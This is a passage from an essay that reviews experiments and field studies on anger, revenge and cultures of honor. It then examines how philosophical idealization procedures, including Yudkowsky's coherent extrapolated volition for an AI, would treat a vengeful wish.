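Buskens and colleagues also measured anger. Responders said that unfair offers made them angrier in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, though they rejected fewer in the impunity game. Sensors on the muscles used in frowning detected a slight reaction to unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict rejection. Responders' general concern for other people's payoffs did predict it. Prosocial responders rejected 46% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, compared with 27% for more individualistic responders. These findings are weaker evidence than the gap in rejections between the two games, because the self-reports came after all 48 games and each responder saw only about 20 unfair offers. An earlier meta-analysis that Buskens and colleagues cite linked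 rejection to both social preferences and aggression.

They present their result as refuting the emotional commitment theory. It does count against the version in which anger overrides every other consideration, because responders took into account what a rejection would do to the proposer. But a disposition can work as a commitment even if it takes consequences into account. A responder who turns down 20% of the money because he wants the proposer to lose 80% ends up poorer and gains nothing later, just like the owner who retaliates after a raid. His willingness to do this can serve as a commitment whether his motive is rage or a settled dislike of unfairness.

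### Punishment its target never learns of

A punisher may still hope to teach the offender something, even if the two will never meet again. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, ruled out this motive by hiding the punishment from the offender.

The experiment, run in Zurich, had three roles. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiplied whatever they handed over by a number between two and six. The trustee chose whether to return nothing, a quarter or half of one player's money, and a computer chose for the other. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it on reducing the trustee's payoff, which fell by 0.20 francs for every 0.10 spent. In the open condition, the trustee got a letter telling him about the punishment. In the hidden condition, he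 got no letter and knew too little about the sums involved to work out from his payment that anyone had punished him. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

The 111 punishers, all men, played 54 of these games, each time with different people. They spent more on punishing trustees who returned nothing than on punishing fair ones, even when the punishment was hidden. They spent less when the computer had chosen the same low amount, so envy doesn't fully explain the punishment. They punished more often and more heavily in the open condition, so telling the offender also mattered to them. They also punished on behalf of the bystander, but less.

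Afterwards, Crockett and colleagues asked the men why they had punished. On a five-point scale, the men rated deterrence at 3.06 on average and retribution at only 1.75. Their answers about deterrence matched their behavior fairly well, with a correlation of 0.42 between how strongly a man endorsed this motive and how much more he spent on open punishment. Their answers about retribution had almost no correlation with their behavior (0.02). Either the men didn't know that they wanted revenge or they didn't like to admit it. In both cases, anyone who relied on what people say about their motives would underestimate how vengeful they are.

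Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, studied what punishers want the offender to know. They recruited 1,959 Americans online and put most of them in pairs. One member of each pair decided how to split a tedious task, adjusting 50 sliders on a screen, and both received the same pay regardless of the split. The experimenters had secretly limited this person's choice to two unfair options, so the partner always got 40 or 45 sliders. The partner could then leave the other person's surprise $1 bonus intact or cut it by 50 or 90 cents, at no cost to themselves.

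When the offender would learn nothing, 43% of partners chose the severe cut, 20% the moderate one and 37% none. When the moderate cut came with a message explaining that the offender had lost money for being unfair, the share choosing it doubled to 41%. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have chosen the severe cut. A message that mentioned the loss but not the reason raised the share to 26%, an increase that could be due to chance.

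In experiments by Crockett and colleagues and by Molnar and colleagues, many people punished offenders who would never find out. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from how they define retribution. Crockett and colleagues call it retribution when people secretly reduce an offender's payoff. Molnar and colleagues call this distributive justice and keep "retributive" for the wish that the offender should feel the loss. They conclude that there is very little evidence for a pure wish to make offenders suffer.

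However, the trade that Molnar's participants made would weaken deterrence, because an offender has less to fear if he expects that an avenger who has explained himself will settle for half the penalty. The trade fits better with the idea that anger is partly a demand for recognition, as in the bargaining theory of Sell and colleagues.

People also punish strategically. In *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game* (Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2021), 199 people in Japan played ten rounds of the game online against a computer that they believed was a person. It offered them 200 of 1,000 coins in most rounds. Half believed that the proposer would react to their decisions, and the others believed that he had fixed all ten offers at the start. Those who thought they could influence later offers rejected unfair ones more often.

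Even when someone punishes with no strategy in mind, the feeling behind it may track his interests. Krasnow and colleagues (2016) studied people who punish others for mistreating a third person. When the punishers didn't know how the offender would treat them, they took the mistreatment as a sign that they would be treated badly too, and this expectation predicted whether they punished. When they did know, they punished based on how they expected to be treated themselves. Krasnow and colleagues infer that the human taste for punishment evolved to defend personal interests. This is compatible with Crockett's result, because a feeling that evolved among neighbors who would meet again could easily persist in a laboratory where people won't.

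### Does showing anger win concessions?

The best-known experiments on this question come from Amsterdam. In the first of three studies in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead found that people concede more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. Van Kleef's doctoral thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes how they tested this.

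Each of 128 students played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and bargained by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract. A perfect deal was worth 760 points, and points earned the students lottery tickets. The buyer was a program that made the same series of offers to everyone. The seller saw a note about what the buyer intended to offer next three times during the bargaining. In one group the notes included angry remarks such as "this offer makes me really angry", in another they expressed happiness, and in a third they gave only the offer.

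| Buyer's apparent emotion | Seller's average demand (points) | Drop in demand from first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 490 | 210 |
| None | 540 | 173 |
| Happy | 553 | 122 |

An angry buyer faced demands about 9% lower than an unemotional one. The buyer's anger made the sellers somewhat angry too, but they still conceded. The second study, with 103 students, tested why. Sellers used the buyer's anger to estimate his limit, and they conceded because they thought he was close to it. When the buyer was already making large concessions, his anger made no difference.

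The experimenters told the sellers that the buyer didn't know anyone would see his remarks, so the sellers had every reason to think the anger was real. This makes the study a good test of how people respond to anger they believe in, but real negotiators have to wonder whether the other side is faking it. The experimenters also stopped the bargaining after six rounds and left out the few sellers who had reached a deal by then, so the results show what sellers demanded but not how often angry buyers would have ended up with no deal. Sellers did come to dislike the angry buyers, rating their impression of the buyer at 1.68 out of 5 when he was angry and 2.75 when he showed no emotion.

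*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (Reed, DeScioli and Pinker, 2014) tested the commitment theory more directly, by measuring whether anger makes a doubtful threat more believable. Proposers in an online ultimatum game had a dollar to divide. Before making an offer, they saw a written demand and a short film of the responder, an actress who looked either angry or neutral. As Reed and DeScioli explain, a demand for half the money is believable on its own, because responders often reject less. A demand for 70% is harder to believe, since the responder would have to give up a fair offer. The angry face raised offers when she demanded 70% and made no difference when she demanded half.

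The theory predicts that pattern, which is also evidence against simpler explanations. If proposers had just wanted to placate an angry woman, they would have offered more in both cases. But the actress never had to decide whether to reject an offer, so the experiment can't show that people who look angry are more likely to carry out their threats.

### When anger backfires

Anger works on an opponent who needs the angry person's agreement. *A Social Functional Approach to Emotions in Bargaining* (2008), by Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues, reports two situations in which it backfired. When proposers could mislead an angry responder about what an offer was worth, they were more inclined to deceive him. When a rejection would do proposers little harm, they offered an angry responder less than a happy one. Similarly, in the raider game, if the owner's retaliation takes only 1 or 2 from the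 raider instead of 10, his temper can't deter a raid worth 4, and it may make the raider like him less.

The target of the anger also matters. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) compared anger at an offer with anger at the person who made it. People gave way when the anger was about their offer, but when it was aimed at them personally, they demanded more than they did from a happy opponent. Harinck and Van Kleef (2012) found that expressing anger also backfired when the parties disagreed about values instead of interests, because it provoked retaliation. These findings pose a difficulty for a theory that covers honor, since quarrels over honor are both personal and about values.

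Faking anger is another risk. *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef, 2013) compared surface acting, in which a negotiator shows anger he doesn't feel, with deep acting, in which he works himself up until he feels it. Surface acting made opponents trust the negotiator less and demand more of him than of someone who showed no emotion. Deep acting made him seem tougher, and opponents demanded less. This supports Frank's argument that people can often detect a false display. But someone who can summon real anger whenever it suits him is still calculating, so deep acting gives him some of the advantages of a temper without committing him to much.

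### Can strangers see a temper in advance?

Anger can prevent an attack only if the opponent knows beforehand that the target would become angry, and an angry face gives that warning only once the anger has started. In *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) tested whether strangers can predict who would become angry.

Researchers photographed and filmed 131 people in Tilburg before telling them that they would be responders in an ultimatum game. Each proposer had €9 and could keep €4 and give €5, or keep €7 and give €2. All 62 responders who received the generous offer accepted it. Of the 69 who received the low one, 20 rejected it. The researchers then showed the pictures to 304 observers in Amsterdam, always pairing someone who had rejected the low offer with someone who had accepted it, and paid the observers for picking out the rejecter.

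Observers who saw photographs were right almost 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Observers who saw silent videos were right 51.7% of the time, which could be luck. They were right about 60% of the time for the quarter of rejecters who had become angriest. The journal version, *Predictably angry* (2018), reports an overall result 10% better than guessing, or again about 55%.

We can compare this with the visibility that the raider game requires. If an observer recognizes the rejecter in a share *q* of pairs and guesses in the rest, he will be right with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. An accuracy of 55% then means that *q* is 0.1, and 60% means 0.2. The owner in the raider game needed *q* to be above 1/3 for his temper to benefit him when most owners don't retaliate. With *q* at 0.1, it would benefit him only if retaliating lost him less than a ninth of what a raid did, or about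 0.44 instead of 2. Judging a pair of photographs is only roughly comparable to a raider sizing up an owner, but the gap in *q* is large.

Faces may contain more information than observers use. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that people with less symmetrical faces were more likely to reject the low offer. An observer who always picked the less symmetrical face would have been right 69% of the time, which corresponds to a *q* of 0.38. But the researchers tested several facial features on a sample with only 20 rejecters, so the result needs to be replicated on new faces before anyone relies on it.

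Results for promises are also mixed. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which two players talked before a prisoner's dilemma. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. Their partners, however, were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return, either because they didn't trust the smile or because they saw a chance to exploit someone who would cooperate. Some other experiments found that smiles encourage the partner to cooperate.

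Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to judge each other from a photograph, because neighbors gossip and remember who took revenge on whom. The weak results with strangers suggest that if a temper does deter attacks, it does so mainly through reputation, as Collins argued against Frank. Codes of honor seem to provide such reputations.

### What honor does to an insulted man

The classic experiments on honor compare white men from the American South, where a tradition of defending one's reputation by force survives, with white men from the North. In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996), Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues invited students at the University of Michigan to what looked like a routine study. As a student walked down a narrow corridor, a man working for the experimenters bumped into him and called him an "asshole".

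Northerners tended to find the insult funny, while southerners tended to get angry. In one of the three experiments, the researchers measured hormones in the students' saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners. It rose by about 40% in students from both regions who weren't insulted. Testosterone, which rises when men prepare for a contest, went up by 12% in insulted southerners and 6% in insulted northerners.

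In another experiment, some students were insulted before each met a very large man walking toward him down a corridor too narrow for two. Southerners who had not been insulted were the most polite, stepping aside when the man was about nine feet away. Insulted southerners kept going until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside. Southerners who were insulted in front of a witness also believed that the witness now thought them less manly.

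These results fit the view that honor is a public commitment. They also show an advantage of living among people who make this commitment, since everyone is more courteous until something goes wrong. But the samples were small and came from one university. The large man was also told not to step aside, so the results don't show whether a real opponent would have backed down.

### Homicide, herding and war

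In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Nisbett and Cohen looked for the same pattern in crime records. White southerners killed each other more often than white northerners did, especially in small towns. The difference was in killings that grew out of arguments, and there was no such gap in killings during robberies and other crimes. In surveys, southerners were more likely than other Americans to approve of violence as a response to an insult or to protect themselves and their families, but no more likely to approve of violence in general.

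Nisbett and Cohen traced the code to herders from the edges of Britain, who settled much of the South. A thief can drive off a herd in a night but can't steal a field, so a herder needs a fearsome reputation more than a farmer does. The evidence for this is uneven. In *Herding and Homicide* (2000), Chu, Rivera and Loftin reanalyzed homicide rates in southern counties and found no support for the supposed link between homicide and land suited to herding. In *A History of Violence* (2014), Grosjean found that counties with more Scottish and Scots-Irish settlers in the eighteenth century have more homicides today, but only in the South. She attributes this to weak courts and government there at the time. In the widest test so far, *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor* (2021), Cao, Enke and colleagues compared societies across the world. They found that people whose ancestors depended on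 herding are more willing to take revenge today, and that conflict is more common where they live.

Homicide records are a poor guide to deterrence because they count only its failures. If a herder's reputation kept thieves away for forty years, the records wouldn't show it. But they do show a harm that the raider game leaves out. In that game only the owner has a temper, so the raider can always stay away. When two men of honor quarrel in a bar, both are committed to not backing down, so neither can avoid a fight the way the raider could.

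In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) compared international disputes under American presidents raised in the South with those under other presidents, expecting the Southerners to care more about a reputation for resolve. Disputes under Southern presidents were about twice as likely to involve American use of force, lasted about twice as long, and were about three times as likely to end in an American victory.

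This is some of the best evidence that honor can win something, but longer disputes with more use of force also kill people and cost money, and most of those losses don't fall on the president. The comparison also has serious limits. The United States has had few Southern presidents, and they differed from the others in party, period and opponents as well as in upbringing. Winning a dispute is also different from deterring one. If honor worked like the owner's temper when raiders can see it, the clearest sign would be challenges that other countries never made.

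### Do vengeful people come out ahead?

A disposition can influence opponents and still leave the person who has it worse off. In the Tilburg ultimatum game, for example, proposers couldn't see whom they were dealing with, and 62 of the 131 made the generous offer. A responder who rejected low offers could therefore expect €2.37 on average, about €1.05 less than one who accepted everything, who could expect €3.42.

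Responders as a group might still have gained from having such people among them, as calculating owners do when enough of their neighbors retaliate. But too few responders in Tilburg rejected low offers to deter a proposer who cared only about money. He would have earned an average of €4.97 from the low offer and €4 from the generous one. The low offer would have earned him less than the generous one only if more than 43% of responders had rejected it. Many proposers may simply have been fair or overestimated the risk of rejection.

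The most direct evidence on whether vengeance helps or harms people in the long run comes from societies where men settled killings by revenge. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had taken part in a killing had more than twice as many wives and about three times as many children as men who hadn't. He suggested that a reputation for swift retaliation protected a man and his relatives. Critics replied that killers tended to be older, which gave them more time to have children, and that the comparison covered only living men, so it left out anyone who had died young in a feud.

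Beckerman and colleagues (2009) did the same analysis among the Waorani of Ecuador, who had some of the highest rates of killing ever recorded, and found the opposite. *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Reproductive Success among the Waorani of Ecuador* reconstructs the raiding careers of 95 warriors. The more aggressive men had no more wives or children than the milder ones, and fewer of their children survived to have children of their own. One explanation Beckerman and colleagues consider is that the Yanomamö left peaceful intervals between rounds of revenge, when a feared man could enjoy his advantages. The Waorani kept raiding, so a man's retaliation was more likely to bring an attack on his own family.

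Both studies count how many children people had, which matters for the evolution of vengefulness but not necessarily for a person deciding whether to keep it. They also concern places without police or courts. For someone who can call the police and sue for damages, a temper prevents fewer thefts, and acting on it may send him to prison. The experiments with students don't show whether a temper still benefits him, because none of them tracks both the fights people get into in daily life and the attacks their temper deters.

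## What extrapolation procedures do to anger, vengeance and honor

Philosophers designed procedures to separate considered values from passing impulses long before anyone thought of extrapolating values for an AI. Several of these procedures contain a rule that affects anger or revenge, and we can compare them by applying each to the same wish. The owner in the raider game has just lost 4 to a raider. He wants to retaliate, though this would make him lose another 2 and the raider lose 10.

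### Judging without anger

Roderick Firth set out the best-known ideal observer theory in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On this theory, to call an act right or wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way. The observer knows every nonmoral fact and can vividly imagine what everybody involved is going through. He is also disinterested, consistent and dispassionate. By "dispassionate", Firth meant that the observer can't feel emotions, such as personal hatred, that are directed at particular people as such.

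The observer treats the owner's wish as a fact about the case. He can fully imagine the owner's rage, but his own reaction involves no hatred of the raider. He might still approve of retaliation, as long as he would approve of it for any owner in the same position. The theory gives a verdict on the act, which may differ from what the owner wants.

Firth accepted that any plausible account of this observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe argues in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that such a being is too remote from human feeling for us to tell how he would react, or why his reactions should bind or motivate us. Rankin (2010) objects to the observer's lack of passion in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, arguing that an ideal judge must be passionate because passion motivates people to act. Her argument shows at most that the judge needs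 some emotions, and anger may not be one of them.

John Rawls used calm differently in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His method, reflective equilibrium, adjusts general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. He first discards judgments that people made with hesitation, while upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain one way or the other, because he thinks these are likely to be mistaken. Edward (2022) finds similar restrictions in other influential moral philosophers and argues against them.

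On the night of the raid, the owner judges that the raider deserves to be ruined. Rawls's rule excludes this judgment because the owner is upset. If he repeats it a year later, calmly and without hesitation, that part of the rule no longer applies. The rule removes anger more reliably than a desire for vengeance that remains after the anger has passed. A code of honor may pass even more easily, since people who live by one can often state it calmly and with complete confidence.

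The owner's temper is worth 4 to him as long as raiders fear it, so he stands to gain from the judgment that men like him are right to retaliate. Read strictly, the rule excluding people who stand to gain would throw out that judgment even if he made it calmly. This is reasonable when the question is what morality requires, because self-interest often distorts moral judgment. But a designer who used the rule to find out what the owner wants would exclude his main reason for wanting his temper.

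### Smith's measured resentment

Adam Smith also used an imaginary judge, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), but his judge can feel resentment. As Ben-Moshe explains, Smith begins with ordinary sympathy. We imagine ourselves in someone else's position, and we approve of his feelings if they match what we feel on his behalf. We also learn to see ourselves as others see us. Then we notice that real onlookers may be misinformed or have something at stake. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we imagine a well-informed onlooker with no stake, whom Smith calls the impartial spectator.

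The spectator resents the raid on the owner's behalf, but less strongly than the owner does. Smith therefore approves of resentment that the victim has lowered to a level the spectator can share. He admires a man who responds to a grave injury with a bystander's indignation instead of a victim's rage, and who wants no more punishment than a neutral person would be glad to see. He also thinks people despise a man who submits to insults.

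Whether this milder resentment still deters raiders depends on how mild it is. In the version of the raider game where the raider can take any amount up to 4, a temper deters him only if he loses more from retaliation than he takes. An owner who follows the spectator is still safe if the spectator would approve of taking 6 from a raider who took 4, but raiding is profitable if the spectator would approve of taking only 3. Smith wrote that nature seems to have given us resentment for defense, and that it makes others afraid to commit the same offense. But in his theory, sympathy determines how much resentment is proper, and that amount may not be enough to deter.

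The spectator's judgment also depends on where he comes from. Smith observed that manners the Russians admired as polite would seem barbarous at the French court. A spectator from a district full of feuds might likewise share a man's fury over a seat in a tavern. Ben-Moshe proposes a second stage, in which people imagine a universal spectator who considers everyone affected, including those local custom ignores. This spectator rules out practices such as slavery. He would also consider the raider's children and the bystanders who die in feuds, so he would probably approve of less revenge than the local spectator does.

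### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test of whether a desire is rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts, including what will probably happen if he satisfies the desire and if he doesn't. He does this without a therapist, and nobody tells him what to value. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade.

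The owner would picture his empty savings, his neglected fields and the goods that revenge won't bring back. Whether he would still want revenge depends partly on how he came to want it. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes how a feeling can spread from its original object to similar ones. We may have good reason to resent a bad teacher, he writes, but it makes no sense to resent a stranger who has the same accent. Facing the facts would probably weaken resentment of the stranger, because it rests on a confusion. The owner is angry at the man who actually raided him, so his anger could well survive. Crockett's Zurich experiment suggests the same, since many men paid for hidden punishment after passing a quiz on how it worked. But they had learned far fewer facts than Brandt's test requires.

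Harsanyi rejects Brandt's test because of what it implies about addiction. If a drug addict's craving survived the test, Brandt would have to call it rational, even if the addict judged that he would be better off without it. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let a psychological procedure outside his control overrule his own judgment. A man who is ashamed of his vengefulness but can't get rid of it could ask the same. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues similarly that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

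The test may also be biased against deterrents, because their benefits are harder to imagine than their losses. The losses from an act of revenge happen to particular people on a particular day, but nobody knows when the raids that a feared temper prevented would have come or who would have led them. A useful temper might therefore fade under the test.

Brandt then asked what moral code people would choose for their society after this exercise. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that their choice would depend mainly on how benevolent they already were. If so, exposure to the facts would not settle whether the code allowed revenge.

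### Ill will and the social total

John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, handled such wishes in two steps. He first defined what is good for a person by that person's informed preferences, meaning what he would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron, who has pneumonia, asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than A, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi refuses to overrule informed preferences by any outside standard. If Peter chooses to become a historian, nobody can call this a mistake because mathematics is a nobler subject.

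If a person would still want revenge when fully informed, revenge is part of what he really prefers. Harsanyi makes an exception for "spurious" preferences, which come from self-deception or inner compulsion, such as a neurotic's urge to keep washing his hands. Uncontrollable rage might count as a compulsion. On Pinker's account, anger deters because it is uncontrollable, so that same trait could disqualify the preferences anger produces.

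The second step is to add up everyone's preferences. Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social total, even when they are a person's true preferences. He argued that the hostile part of someone's personality should not count when we define the common good. The owner's loss of 4 counts toward the total, but his wish to see the raider suffer does not.

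Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, explains why utilitarians want a rule like this. If they count only how much utility people get, they must treat a sadist's gain from being indulged the same way as a starving person's gain from being fed. But *Individual preferences and social justice* attributes to Harsanyi the view that social utility is an aggregate of individual utilities. The rule fits awkwardly with that view because, by Harsanyi's own account, a person who wants revenge really does prefer it.

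What the rule excludes is also unclear. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from the punishment of people who violate social norms, which it treats as more prosocial. Retaliation after a raid could be either. The owner's wish sounds like malice if he says "I want that man to suffer", but like a view about justice if he says "I want raiders punished". Harsanyi's list includes resentment, so a strict reading would exclude both wishes, but a designer who left resentment off the list would keep the second.

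### The four conditions in CEV

Yudkowsky starts from people as they are and asks how their wishes would change under four conditions. He calls the result their volition, as opposed to their decisions.

The first condition is that they "knew more". Anger that rests on a mistake would disappear. A cattle owner who blames his neighbor for missing animals would stop wanting revenge once he learned that they had strayed. But if he learned that the neighbor had stolen them, knowing more would make him angrier. He would also learn how much his reputation protects him, but his anger may or may not survive that knowledge.

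The second condition is that they "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. His example is a person who wants to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer that. Similarly, the owner might realize that a strong gate would deter raiders as well as his temper does. This condition changes his choice of means, so it affects vengeance more if he wants it for safety than if he wants the raider to suffer.

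More knowledge and better thinking might also change what someone wants. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, imagines someone who is inclined to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma until he studies game theory and starts to defect. It asks whether game theory has helped him achieve his goal or deleted one of his goals. A man who keeps his word out of honor could change in the same way. One reader replied that the defector has confused himself, because avoiding harm to the other player was a good goal and game theory gives him no reason to drop it. This is a good answer if he cared about the other player all along, but it is less reassuring if he kept promises out of habit and never asked himself why.

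The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky thinks everyone has traits they would change if they could, and he wants the extrapolation to include the wish to be better. He distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what we wish we were. His list of what is best in humanity includes love, fairness, moral argument and even mischief, but not anger, vengeance or honor. The list doesn't determine the result, but it suggests what he expects people to wish for.

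The fourth condition is that they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include how people would influence one another, especially the social forces that make them nicer, rather than extrapolate each person in isolation. This condition probably matters most for honor, which depends on what the neighbors think. If a whole district grew up farther together, its honor code might become stricter, or everyone might realize that they would gladly drop it if the others did too. Yudkowsky also allows the extrapolation to ignore social influences that people judge not worth following, which might include a code that survives by shaming anyone who hesitates.

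### Fred, Steve and the wish to hate nobody

The story of Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, shows how the third condition could remove a vengeful wish. Fred says he wants to protect other people from Steve. If that were his real reason, the extrapolation would depend mainly on whether Steve does hurt people. But Yudkowsky supposes we can look inside Fred's mind and see that it isn't.

In Yudkowsky's story, Fred hopes to hate nobody, and he expresses this as a wish to become a celestial being of pure energy, a myth his people believe in. His wish to be free of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he learns more and stops believing in the myth. The final step of the extrapolation is to work out what he would think if he hated Steve less, and he would then reject the plan.

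That final step proves little on its own, because weakening any feeling will usually stop a person from wanting what it made him want. A father who loved his children less might no longer want to spend his evenings with them, and might regret the evenings he had already given up, but that doesn't show that he doesn't really want to spend time with them now. Fred's case is different because Fred wants to hate less, whereas the father doesn't want to love less. A vengeful man who thinks it entirely proper to hate a raider is more like the father, so Fred's story gives us no reason to remove that man's vengefulness.

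In Yudkowsky's story, Fred's hatred also brings him no benefit. Suppose Steve used to beat Fred's brother, and stopped only when he heard how much Fred hated him. Fred could still hope to become someone who hates nobody, but he would have to weigh this against his brother's safety. None of the steps in the story requires anyone to show Fred this trade-off. The AI could include it under "knew more", but it would have to do so before working out whether Fred wants to lose his hatred.

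### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three rough measures of how far we should rely on an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance result, need long education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

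Vengeful wishes can do badly on spread, muddle and distance. The owner might become a forgiving old man or a bitter one, depending on events that nobody can predict. He might feel ashamed if he let the raid pass and sickened if he retaliated, which is a clear case of muddle. On the night of the raid, nobody could convince him in one conversation that he doesn't really want revenge. Yudkowsky rates Fred's change of heart as medium distance too, but suspects we would call it short if people routinely modified their own minds.

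These measures weaken requests for specific acts more than they weaken warnings. Yudkowsky wants even very remote future selves to be able to stop an act that people would regret, but he wants the AI to require much more agreement and predictability before it does something specific on their advice. Retaliation is a specific act that harms someone, so a wish for it would have to meet a much higher standard than an objection to it. The same caution could interfere with any commitment that requires a sacrifice later, including some promises. However, Yudkowsky revises this part within the same document, and comes to think that these rules may belong in the world people choose afterwards rather than in the initial procedure.

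### Why love might add up and hatred cancel

CEV acts only on wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people's strongly disagree. A mild, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Strong emotion and settled philosophy both add to a wish's weight. If hatred survived the four conditions, its intensity would count in its favor.

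Yudkowsky nevertheless expects love to outweigh hatred. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, he writes, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone. The hatreds cancel out, while wishes like Gandhi's add up. Suppose that two clans have 100 members each and everyone wants the other clan ruined. Each wish for ruin has 100 supporters and 100 opponents. If just ten people in each clan also want both clans to flourish, nobody opposes the wish that his own clan flourish.

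This argument works against hatreds that oppose each other, but not against a hatred that nearly everyone shares, such as hatred of a notorious murderer. It also fails against a general rule. Members of both clans could agree that anyone who raids a neighbor should suffer for it, even if each clan is thinking mainly of the other. Such a rule could cohere very well, and it would preserve much of vengeance's deterrent effect.

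Extrapolation would probably keep some parts of honor and discard others. Men who each want others to give way to them have conflicting wishes, which would tend to cancel out. The part of honor that makes promises credible is much more likely to survive, because almost everyone gains from living among people who keep their word.

### Why not simply leave hatred out?

Yudkowsky considers and rejects a design that extrapolates compassion but leaves out hatred from the start, which might appeal to someone who dislikes the uncertainty. A programmer who decides that compassion is good and hatred is bad does so with a human mind, and the AI already extrapolates that ability to judge, under the wish to be better people. Yudkowsky would therefore rather have the AI work out everyone's judgment than have the programmers substitute their own.

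Even after extrapolation, perhaps only 20% of people would care about being nice. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since this wouldn't harm the majority. Yudkowsky calls such an outcome a real possibility, but he still wouldn't have the programmers rule it out in advance, because that would complicate the design and might exclude something that made more sense than they realized. He would let them switch the AI off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the result, but not steer it.

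His refusal has a limit, though. If the first attempt produced a bad result, he would allow perhaps two more. One of his suggestions for these is to extrapolate an idealized human with "an initial push toward altruism", which is close to the design he rejected.

Yudkowsky's main argument is about fairness. He imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence and honestly fear making a mistake, asks what advice he would give them, and follows that advice himself. The same test applies to anger. A programmer who thinks vengeance is obviously a defect wouldn't want a programmer from a culture of honor to delete forgiveness as a form of cowardice. If neither can trust the other to choose, both have a reason to leave the choice to the people whose values the AI extrapolates.

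In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky again insists that programmers must not impress their personal values on an AI, and should instead have it combine the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach and act on what has the most coherent support. The economist Robin Hanson replied that a preference for this procedure is still the programmers' own preference, and that many people would see building such an AI as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that a man who divides a pie equally isn't on the same moral level as one who takes it all, even though both are doing what they want. This is a fair answer to the charge of selfishness, but the choice of procedure can still favor one side. A procedure based on who people wish they were favors traits they admire, and a man may depend on his temper for protection without admiring it.

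Yudkowsky adds another safeguard, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", under which a person's volition should take into account only the desires and traits he would want it to. If Fred doesn't want his hatred to count, it is excluded by his choice rather than the programmers'. The same clause keeps a person's vengefulness if he wants it to count.

### Two kinds of screening and a missing check

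Firth, Rawls and Brandt screen wishes by the person's state of mind, accepting whatever he would judge or want when he is calm or has faced the facts. Harsanyi screens them by content, excluding ill will from his social total however calm and well informed the person is. The table applies both screens to the owner, with calm as the required state, and they give different results.

| The owner's wish | Screening by state | Screening by content |
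|---|---|---|
| In a rage, he wants the raider to suffer | Removed | Removed |
| A year later, he calmly wants the same | Kept | Removed |
| In a rage, he wants his goods back | Removed | Kept |
| A year later, he calmly wants his goods back | Kept | Kept |

CEV combines the two. Its four conditions improve the state in which people form their wishes, and each person can then exclude particular desires because of their content. Smith's spectator doesn't fit neatly into either category, because he mainly limits how strong a person's resentment may be.

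Neither screening by state nor screening by content tests whether a disposition benefits the person who has it. Suppose two owners have the same temper, but raiders can recognize it only in the first. His temper protects him, while the second man's only adds to his losses. If both men feel and want the same things, either screen gives the same result for both.

To tell them apart, a designer would have to evaluate the disposition as a policy, counting the raids it prevents as well as the retaliation it leads to. The designer would need to estimate how well raiders can read each owner and how many raiders cannot be deterred, and would also have to consult the owner's idealized self before a raid, not after one.

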